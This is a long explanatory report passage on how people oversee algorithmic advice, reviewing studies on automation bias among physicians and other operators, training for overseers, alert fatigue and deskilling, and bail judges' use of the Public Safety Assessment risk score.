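The best-known test of whether training protects professionals from automation bias comes from Pakistan. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual resources and, if they wanted, diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen physicians and gave the other 22 the unaltered recommendations.

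Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participating physicians got points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis, and proposing sensible next steps, so they could lose marks for poor reasoning even if their final diagnosis was right.

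Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they scored about 62% on the flawed ones, 23 points lower. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the flawed advice probably lowered the scores of those who read it by even more.

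Twenty hours of training still left physicians susceptible to flawed AI advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the course's effect would require giving the same flawed advice to physicians who had not taken it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. On this view, a mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook might have done as much harm, so the result is weak evidence of a bias toward machines in particular. The trial could not settle this because no group received the same errors attributed to a human. The 14 points therefore measure the harm from bad advice, and how much of that harm came from automation bias is unknown.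 If physicians trust ChatGPT in particular too much, lessons about ChatGPT may help. But if they trust any fluent, plausible diagnosis too much, they need practice in testing diagnoses against the patient's findings.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial that tested whether trained physicians benefit from using a language model. Researchers trained 60 physicians, again in Pakistan, and then randomly gave half of them access to a model in addition to conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

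This is a large benefit, and the training might explain it, since an earlier trial found almost none. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from AI support when it comes with literacy training.

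The comparison between the two trials has two weaknesses. Physicians without a model scored 42.6% in the Pakistani trial and 74% in the other, so the Pakistani group had far more room to improve. Both arms of the Pakistani trial had also taken the course, so it tested the effect of access to a model, not the effect of training.

The language model working alone also beat the trained physicians who used it, by 11.5 points. In the earlier trial, it beat physicians without access to it by 16 points. Part of the 11.5-point gap may come from physicians wording their prompts badly, which can produce worse answers than the researchers got. But some of it probably comes from physicians who saw a good answer and didn't follow it. A course that only teaches doctors to be suspicious would lead them to reject more good answers.

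### Practice on cases where the system fails

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin has run a series of experiments in which people supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid raises an alarm when something breaks and suggests a diagnosis. The operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings. The operator also has side tasks to do at the same time.

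In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students on this task and warned all of them that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid failed to report two of ten faults during training. In the later test, the aid worked properly for nine faults but did not report the tenth. Among the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced failures in training.

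Two further results suggest limits to this kind of practice. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the groups hardly differed (22% against 18%). By then the other students had also experienced a real failure, which seems to have taught them about as much as the training had taught the trained students. And when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with roughly equal numbers in each group. They had learned to watch for missed alarms but not to doubt diagnoses. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention when the aid gave no alarm.

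Practice on paid-off debts will therefore probably do little to help a bank's officers spot forged payslips. Bahner and colleagues recommend training on every function of the system and the ways each can fail.

A larger experiment gives some idea of how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students work with the aid for either half an hour or two hours. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. At the end of the session the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Students who had seen the early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it. In the two-hour sessions, they looked at 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others.

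Of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Requiring an officer to open every document in a file would not prevent it, and a log of her clicks would make her work look thorough.

In the same year, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the experiments, which Manzey also co-wrote, because they support only the claim that training can reduce the bias. The 4.5% figure is still above zero, and a warning alone had left one student in five following the aid. The conditions were also favourable: the participants were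 engineering students, the sessions lasted hours, and the instruments always held the right answer, which a loan file often doesn't.

Without such an answer to check against, seeing failures can simply make people trust the system less. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people debug an AI system, expecting that examining its performance critically would teach them when to rely on it. In their study of 234 participants, debugging did not improve how appropriately people relied on the system. People relied on it less overall, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses early on.

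### Tutorials on one model's weak spots

If officers knew where a model goes wrong, they could doubt its advice in those cases. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), an early attempt to teach this, gave crowd workers selected examples and let them draw their own conclusions about when the AI was reliable. Workers who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, but only about half of all the workers could accurately describe the AI's weak areas.

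Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, therefore had software write the lessons. It works in four steps:

1. Collect cases that record what people decided alone, when they chose to rely on the AI, and who was right.
2. Turn each case into a point in a mathematical space, so that similar cases lie close together.
3. Search for regions where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habits, either by relying on the AI more or by ignoring it.
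4. Have a language model describe each region in words, then correct the description by showing it cases that the words fit but the region does not contain, and the reverse.

The learner then gets a lesson on each region. She tries a case, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and reads the rule with more examples. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

The main test asked people whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. The AI's accuracy varied widely by type of image, at 90% for those with more than five lights and 62% for those with one to four. Each group had about 50 people. Those who used the AI without lessons were right 77.2% of the time, while those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6% of the time and decided faster. The AI alone was right 79% of the time, so this was a rare case in which people and a machine together did better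 than either alone.

The lessons had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Another group got no lessons but saw the rules on screen as recommendations while they worked. They scored 69.8% and took about six seconds longer per question, although the drop in accuracy could be due to chance.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain the failure. They began by asking whether language models even have weak spots worth teaching, which they judged with two measures for any group of questions:

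coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

A pattern with low coverage isn't worth an officer's time, and one with a low error ratio will make her doubt answers that are mostly right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five patterns that met this minimum, covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

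These are old models and easy problems, but the comparison counts against tutorials. An officer who perfectly learned GPT-4o's one weak spot would still have no warning about 89% of its errors. If stronger models make rarer and more scattered mistakes, there will be less to teach. Error patterns also differ between models, so a bank would have to write a new tutorial whenever its vendor replaced the scoring model.

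Stringham and colleagues next tested how well software could find the known patterns. Mozannar's method scored 3.25 out of 5 at best, which usually meant that its descriptions left out something important. A simpler method, showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common, scored close to 4. Poor lessons may be part of why the original training failed.

Mozannar and colleagues had measured success by how many questions people got right with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured how well people could predict the AI's failures. They asked 20 participants whether they would use the AI for each question, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the gain was larger among people without graduate training in computer science. But participants also applied the lessons to questions they didn't fit.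 On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at predicting failures dropped from 64% to 12%.

I would not read too much into 18 out of 20, because the participants were doctoral students and their friends, they answered the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group. The new measure is also easier to satisfy than the old one. An officer who correctly distrusts a score still has to work out the right decision, and Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help someone who can't do that herself.

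### Skill in the task itself

Expertise helps overseers judge AI advice, but it does not fully solve the problem. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

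| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right. On the wrong suggestions, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but still got most of the images wrong. Nearly a third of the 40 suggestions were false, far more than any hospital would accept from a real product, so the percentages will not carry over to practice. Other medical studies show the same trend. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more as an output gets harder to check.

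Experts can also make mistakes because they examine the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported each answer, then answered again. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

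When physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and questions where a citation can be found to support a wrong answer may be harder. Still, most courses on AI teach people to check the sources, and here doing so sometimes led physicians away from the correct answer. Chanda and colleagues found that checking sources helped when the AI was right. Physicians who saw a supporting citation adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time, against 34% otherwise.

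In practice, an organisation gets the kind of skill that takes ten years of experience by hiring people who already have it, because a course cannot replace that experience. The organisation then has to avoid losing that skill.

### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

Even a well-trained overseer may stop responding to warnings if she gets too many. Hospitals knew this problem as alert fatigue long before language models. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings their prescribing software gave about risks such as allergies and drug interactions. Many of those overrides were surely right, since much of this software warns about trivial risks, but a doctor who dismisses most warnings may dismiss an important one too.

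In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially when the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. The researchers did not find that responses to a new alert declined over time. If these results hold for AI oversight, an employer will gain more from removing useless warnings than from a refresher course on taking warnings seriously. An employer that flags too many files for review may also teach officers that a flag usually means nothing.

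Loss of skill is harder to fix, because overseers need practice to stay skilled and get less of it once the system does the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may no longer notice what a draft leaves out.

The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

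The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, pointed to organisational changes that the researchers had not measured. The expert also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits in ways that made them perform worse without the AI. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined before it was reversed would be no better off.

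Laboratory work suggests the same over a much shorter period. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three versions of the spacecraft aid. People had trouble returning to manual control after using the version that carried out the whole repair once they had confirmed it. So how much work the designer leaves to the overseer also affects how long she retains her training.

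### What financial education suggests about credit

Loan applicants could also benefit from training, since those who understand credit records are more likely to notice an incorrect one. The most closely related large body of evidence is on money management courses, and two meta-analyses of it reach conflicting conclusions.

Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014), in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors*, pooled 201 studies and found that financial education explained 0.1% of the variation in what people later did with their money. The effect was weaker in low-income samples and faded over time. Even courses with many hours of teaching had almost no effect on behaviour 20 months later.

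In *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) analysed only randomized experiments, which by then numbered 76 and had more than 160,000 participants. They found effects at least three times as large, about a fifth of a standard deviation for knowledge and a tenth for behaviour, and no clear sign that the effects faded quickly.

The later estimate deserves more weight as a measure of the courses' effects, because random assignment rules out many other explanations. Still, the two estimates agree that teaching changes what people know more than what they do, and a tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect. If a course improved loan officers' performance by that much, a catch rate of 50% would rise to about 54%. To detect such a change reliably, a bank would need roughly 2,400 seeded errors in each group.

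Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer recommend "just-in-time" education, which reaches people shortly before the decision it is meant to improve. This seems right for loan applicants, because most people apply every few years at most and will have forgotten a course by the time a lender refuses them. A few plain sentences in the refusal letter about what to check would reach them when they need it.

### Designing training that has a chance

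A bank would do better to train its officers on its scoring model's past mistakes than to lecture them about AI. The officers should practise on files like the ones they will see at work, with the same records and time limit, and find out after each file whether they were right. The course has to include every type of mistake the bank wants them to catch, since practice on one type seems to help little with others.

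Training also has to include plenty of files that the model got right. Officers who practise only on mistakes may conclude that the model is usually wrong, when it is right 97% of the time. At the hypothetical lender that reviews a million files, cutting the false override rate from 2% to 1% would prevent reviewers from overriding 9,700 correct decisions. To correct 9,700 more of the model's errors, they would have to raise their catch rate by 32 percentage points.

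It is unclear how long such a course should last. The Berlin students changed their behaviour after one or two failures, and Stringham's participants finished the lessons and both tests within 75 minutes. Qazi and colleagues did not compare 20 hours of training with two hours or with none. A bank could make that comparison by randomly assigning new officers to the short or the long version and testing both groups with seeded errors. It should also include a group that starts without training, if only for a few weeks, because the physician trials lacked one.

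A lender can build refresher training into the job by occasionally planting an error and telling the officer afterwards whether she caught it, as airports do. To maintain her own skill, she could decide some files before seeing the score, much as pilots regularly fly without the autopilot. Employers can also add reminders at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this approach on 72 trained physicians.

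Training costs little per corrected error if each overseer sees many suspect files. Suppose the lender sends its officers only the 50,000 flagged files, which at 20 minutes each would occupy about ten officers. A 20-hour course and half an hour of refreshers a month would take each officer 26 hours in the first year, or $1,040 at $40 an hour. If the catch rate rose from 55% to 60% and nothing else changed, the ten officers would correct 900 more errors, at about $12 each, excluding the cost of preparing the material. Staff turnover would raise the cost because every replacement needs the full course.

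But if the course also made officers more suspicious of correct decisions, raising the false override rate from 2% to 5%, they would overturn 960 more correct decisions. The lender would have spent $10,400 on the course and ended up slightly worse off. A test that counted only the errors officers caught would still make the course look successful.

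## Bail judges using risk scores

Bail judges already have much of what a course for overseers is meant to provide. They routinely make release decisions, know criminal law, and are free to ignore an algorithm's recommendation whenever they disagree with it. Fourteen of the 41 policies in Green's survey rely on this kind of discretion. If professional skill and full authority were enough to correct an algorithm, the corrections should be visible in bail decisions.

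### From nine facts to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides on what terms the person can go home while the case continues. One option is release on one's own recognizance, which costs nothing as long as the defendant comes back to court. Another is cash bail, a sum the defendant must deposit before leaving jail. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail. The judge tries to keep defendants from missing court dates or committing new crimes without jailing people who would have done neither.

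The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges for bail decisions. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history, and leaves out race and gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

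A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these results into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. Each jurisdiction has its own version, based on its laws, its resources and how much risk it will tolerate. Two counties can therefore have different recommendations for the same scores, and a judge who rejects a recommendation may be disagreeing with the county's policy rather than with the scores.

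The arithmetic is simple, and the printout lists the nine inputs and the events in the defendant's record behind them. It is harder for a judge to know how far to trust the result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites an analysis of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and another who did not, a tool rates the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the tools leave many errors for a judge to correct.

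### The outcomes nobody observes

It is hard to find out whether judges correct errors in the risk scores, because nobody observes how a detained person would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 800 miss court or commit a new crime. The misconduct rate among those released is 15%, and it would be the same whether the 200 people she detained were the most dangerous defendants or would all have come back to court.

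Judges see things that the risk score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report. If they detain people for such reasons, detained people differ from released people with the same score, and we cannot assume that the two groups would have behaved alike. Because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released, a court also cannot count right and wrong decisions and put them into the break-even formula.

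### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

Some questions about judges can be answered without knowing what defendants would have done. Kentucky has used some kind of bail algorithm since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The law professor Megan Stevenson, who studied the results, noted in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that there was almost no evidence on how such tools affected jailing, crime or racial disparities once courts adopted them.

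Her figures concern how often judges released people, which court records show for everyone. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (The Intercept, 2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. If judges had followed every recommendation, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points (American Constitution Society, 2018). These figures measure slightly different things, but judges clearly left many recommendations unfollowed and later moved back toward their earlier practice.

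Stevenson told The Intercept that judges were going back to their old ways. Changes in the law may also have played a part. *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*, in Criminal Legal News, mentions that later changes gave judges more room to ignore recommendations. Release rates don't show whether the judges were wrong to depart from the tool.

The economist Alex Albright's 2019 paper *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a release recommendation for a moderate-risk defendant who was Black than for one who was white. According to Criminal Legal News, judges treated "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Albright's comparison also avoids the selective labels problem, because it uses judges' decisions rather than defendants' outcomes. Its weakness is that two defendants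 with the same risk level may differ in ways that only the judge could see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study that found a similar pattern in Virginia, where departures from a sentencing algorithm's advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants.

### Which judges beat the algorithm

To judge the quality of overrides, researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023, since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did this for a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to adopt a pretrial risk score. The city's law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and not whether a defendant deserves punishment, so researchers can fairly grade judges on misconduct alone.

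Their method compares each judge with the algorithm in three steps:

1. For a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants, find the score below which the algorithm would also release 80%.
2. Estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score went free. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The researchers plot misconduct against the share of these low-scoring people that each judge releases, and extend the line to 100%.
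3. Compare that estimate with the misconduct rate among the people the judge actually released.

Matching the release rates keeps a lenient judge from looking bad merely because she is lenient. Step 2 is the weak point because the line may extend beyond what any real judge has done. Angelova and colleagues tried other ways of extending the line, including one that only sets upper and lower limits, and got similar results.

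On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by picking their overrides at random.

An earlier study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, suggests why so many judges fall short. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with high-risk defendants accused of minor offences. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual reasoning more consistently.

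### Two randomised trials

A court can also test a score by hiding it from judges in some cases. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran such a test in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all received the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings, and none of them received either in the other half.

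*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. The score moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for instance, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of defendants went on to commit a new offence in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

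They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that requiring a small cash bail, instead of releasing people without payment, would prevent misbehaviour by only about 5% of arrested people and would not change how the rest behave.

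This makes the null result almost inevitable. In an interim sample, the score led judges to match the recommendation in about 6% more decisions. If bail changes the behaviour of one person in 20, and these additional decisions were no better targeted than usual, the score would have changed the outcome in about three cases per thousand, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

The interim sample comes from a follow-up study, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), in which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. They tested whether the score reduced two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended. The second kind cannot normally be observed, but randomisation let them measure how its rate differed between the groups.

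In a hypothetical example, 2,000 cases are split at random into 1,000 where judges see the score and 1,000 where they don't. With the score, judges release 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and without it they release 580. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the score must therefore have imposed unnecessary cash bail on about 20 more of them. This method gives the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total number of errors in either.

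It also requires that defendants not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change their behaviour. In Dane County the defence lawyers also had the score and could have told their clients, but this seems unlikely to matter much.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. They also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendations. Randomisation allowed them to estimate only a range, because no defendant's case was decided by the PSA alone. Following the recommendations would still have produced clearly more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in new offences. The judge's own decisions were preferable if one counts an unnecessary cash bail as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive.

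This study and Angelova and colleagues' address different questions, although their findings appear to be opposite. In the Dane County cases decided without the score, the judge imposed cash bail on 25% of people, while the PSA recommended it for 36%. A harsher rule produces more unnecessary bail even if it ranks defendants well, and the county could have made the rule milder by rewriting its Decision Making Framework. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in harshness by matching release rates. They also studied another city and another tool, so the PSA may have predicted less accurately.

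A second trial, in four Utah counties, had nearly the opposite results. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in which judges decided from files alone, without a hearing or lawyers. The table compares the two trials. Each figure is a percentage of all cases in its group.

| | Dane, no score | Dane, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
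| PSA and judge both favoured release | 54.1 | 57.3 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| PSA favoured release, judge set cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| PSA favoured cash bail, judge released | 20.7 | 17.1 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| PSA and judge both favoured cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 | 29.0 | 30.3 |
| Total agreement | 69.9 | 75.5 | 42.3 | 48.3 |

Utah's judges were far harsher than the PSA's recommendations. They set cash bail for about 80% of the people the PSA would have recommended for release when they didn't see the score, and for about 72% when they did. In both Utah and Dane County, seeing the score raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Dane County's judges agreed with the PSA three times in four when they saw it, but they would have agreed 70% of the time without it, so their agreement rate alone doesn't show automation bias.

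Because judges in Utah made these decisions from paperwork alone, Imai and colleagues had another way to address selective labels. They obtained everything the judge had read, including the arresting officer's sworn statement, and used a language model to condense the text into variables. They could then compare defendants who had similar files but got different decisions. This works only if the variables capture everything in the file that both influenced the judge and predicts the defendant's behaviour.

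Their main point is that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would commit no crime with or without bail, some would offend in both cases, some would offend only if released, and a few might offend only because of the bail. Whether the PSA improved Utah's decisions therefore depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail itself. Because the PSA made judges more lenient, it looks better the more harmful one considers bail to be.

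### Can judges learn to override well?

In the mid-Atlantic city, the successful judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so experience on the bench evidently does not make a judge good at overriding risk scores. The two groups also had similar demographics and political affiliations, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues trace the difference to private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the algorithm. Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs similarly and overrode it about equally often. But the weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating circumstances that predict more. They also relied more on cash bail, while the stronger judges more often ordered counselling or addiction treatment.

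The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. This did not detectably reduce misconduct.

When surveyed about how they decide on cash bail, the weaker judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges emphasised mental health, substance abuse and money. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the relevant facts, for instance by considering what a defendant can afford before setting bail.

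That lesson would be inexpensive to teach, but the study did not test whether teaching it improves judges' decisions. The study covered 62 judges, so the successful 10% are about six people, and the habits they share may not be the reason they do well. Judges may also find it harder to learn to ignore a shocking case from last week than to learn a list of relevant facts. A court could test the lesson by giving it to a randomly chosen group of judges first and comparing their later overrides with those of judges still waiting for it, though a test with 62 judges would detect only a large improvement.

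Another possibility is to let only judges with good records override the risk scores freely. Angelova and colleagues ask how to constrain the least skilled judges, and their results suggest that one rule for all judges wastes the skill of the best. But a court needs many cases per judge to tell skill from luck, and restricting some judges' discretion because of a statistical estimate would be hard to defend to those judges.

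### Default release

A court can also change the procedure around the judge by making release the default recommendation for most low-risk people, so that a judge has to depart from it to do anything else. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found good evidence that this kind of recommendation affects decisions. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores, but in June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations for cases below a certain score. Albright used this cutoff to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

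The judges already had the scores, so better information cannot explain the increase. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say she followed the official advice. On this account, some of the harshness in bail decisions comes from fear of blame, which a course on prediction would not reduce.

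A judge who detains people has the same protection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A default can therefore push judges either way, so the choice of cutoff matters more than the officials who write the framework may realize.

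MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county changed other policies along with the PSA, so the score may not be the reason. This result and the Dane County estimate that bail affects only about one person in 20 are some reassurance about the risks of releasing more people. Kentucky's experience is the main reason for caution, since a default does little once judges get used to overriding it.

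### Written reasons for departures

Most states leave use of the score to the judge's discretion. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, point out that criminal justice lacks regulation found elsewhere in law, such as set assessment criteria and standards for judicial review. Requiring judges to give a written reason each time they depart from the score would be a modest start. The Dane County and Utah trials varied only whether the judge saw the score, so they do not show what this requirement would achieve.

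Like other reporting duties, requiring judges to write down their reasons for overriding a risk score would probably reduce overrides. In the mid-Atlantic city, fewer overrides would help even if nobody read the reasons, because most judges chose their overrides badly. In Dane County, fewer overrides could do harm, because judges there mostly overrode the PSA to release people, and following it would have meant more unnecessary bail. A court should therefore find out which way its judges err before it makes overrides harder.

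Courts could also check judges' reasons against outcomes. If judges had to name the fact that the score had missed, a court could check after a year whether defendants released because of a new job or a place in treatment had returned to court. It could not check reasons for detention in the same way, because detained defendants never had the chance to show that they would have returned.

### Feedback on outcomes

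Feedback seems to help people predict whether offenders will reoffend. In experiments described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, lay people did this fairly well when they learned after each forecast whether they had been right. Participants did considerably worse in other experiments that gave no immediate feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues more generally that seeing outcomes helps people assess their own accuracy and an AI's, and decide how to combine their judgment with the AI's.

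Judges cannot get feedback this complete. They may hear that a released defendant committed a crime, but they cannot learn whether a detained one would have, so the feedback they get will tend to make them harsher. The mid-Atlantic judges' reaction to violent cases suggests that news of individual failures could make decisions worse.

A summary of each judge's results might avoid this. A court that assigns cases at random could show each judge how many of the people she released missed court or offended, alongside the figures for colleagues who release a similar share. She would then see how well she chooses whom to release compared with them, without giving too much weight to a single bad case. Neither randomised trial tested this kind of feedback.

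### Defence challenges to the score

A defence lawyer can contest the score's inputs, its forecast or the recommendation. The California Policy Lab reported in 2024 that early legal counsel reduces jail time and improves case outcomes, but this finding concerns legal representation as a whole, not challenges to risk scores.

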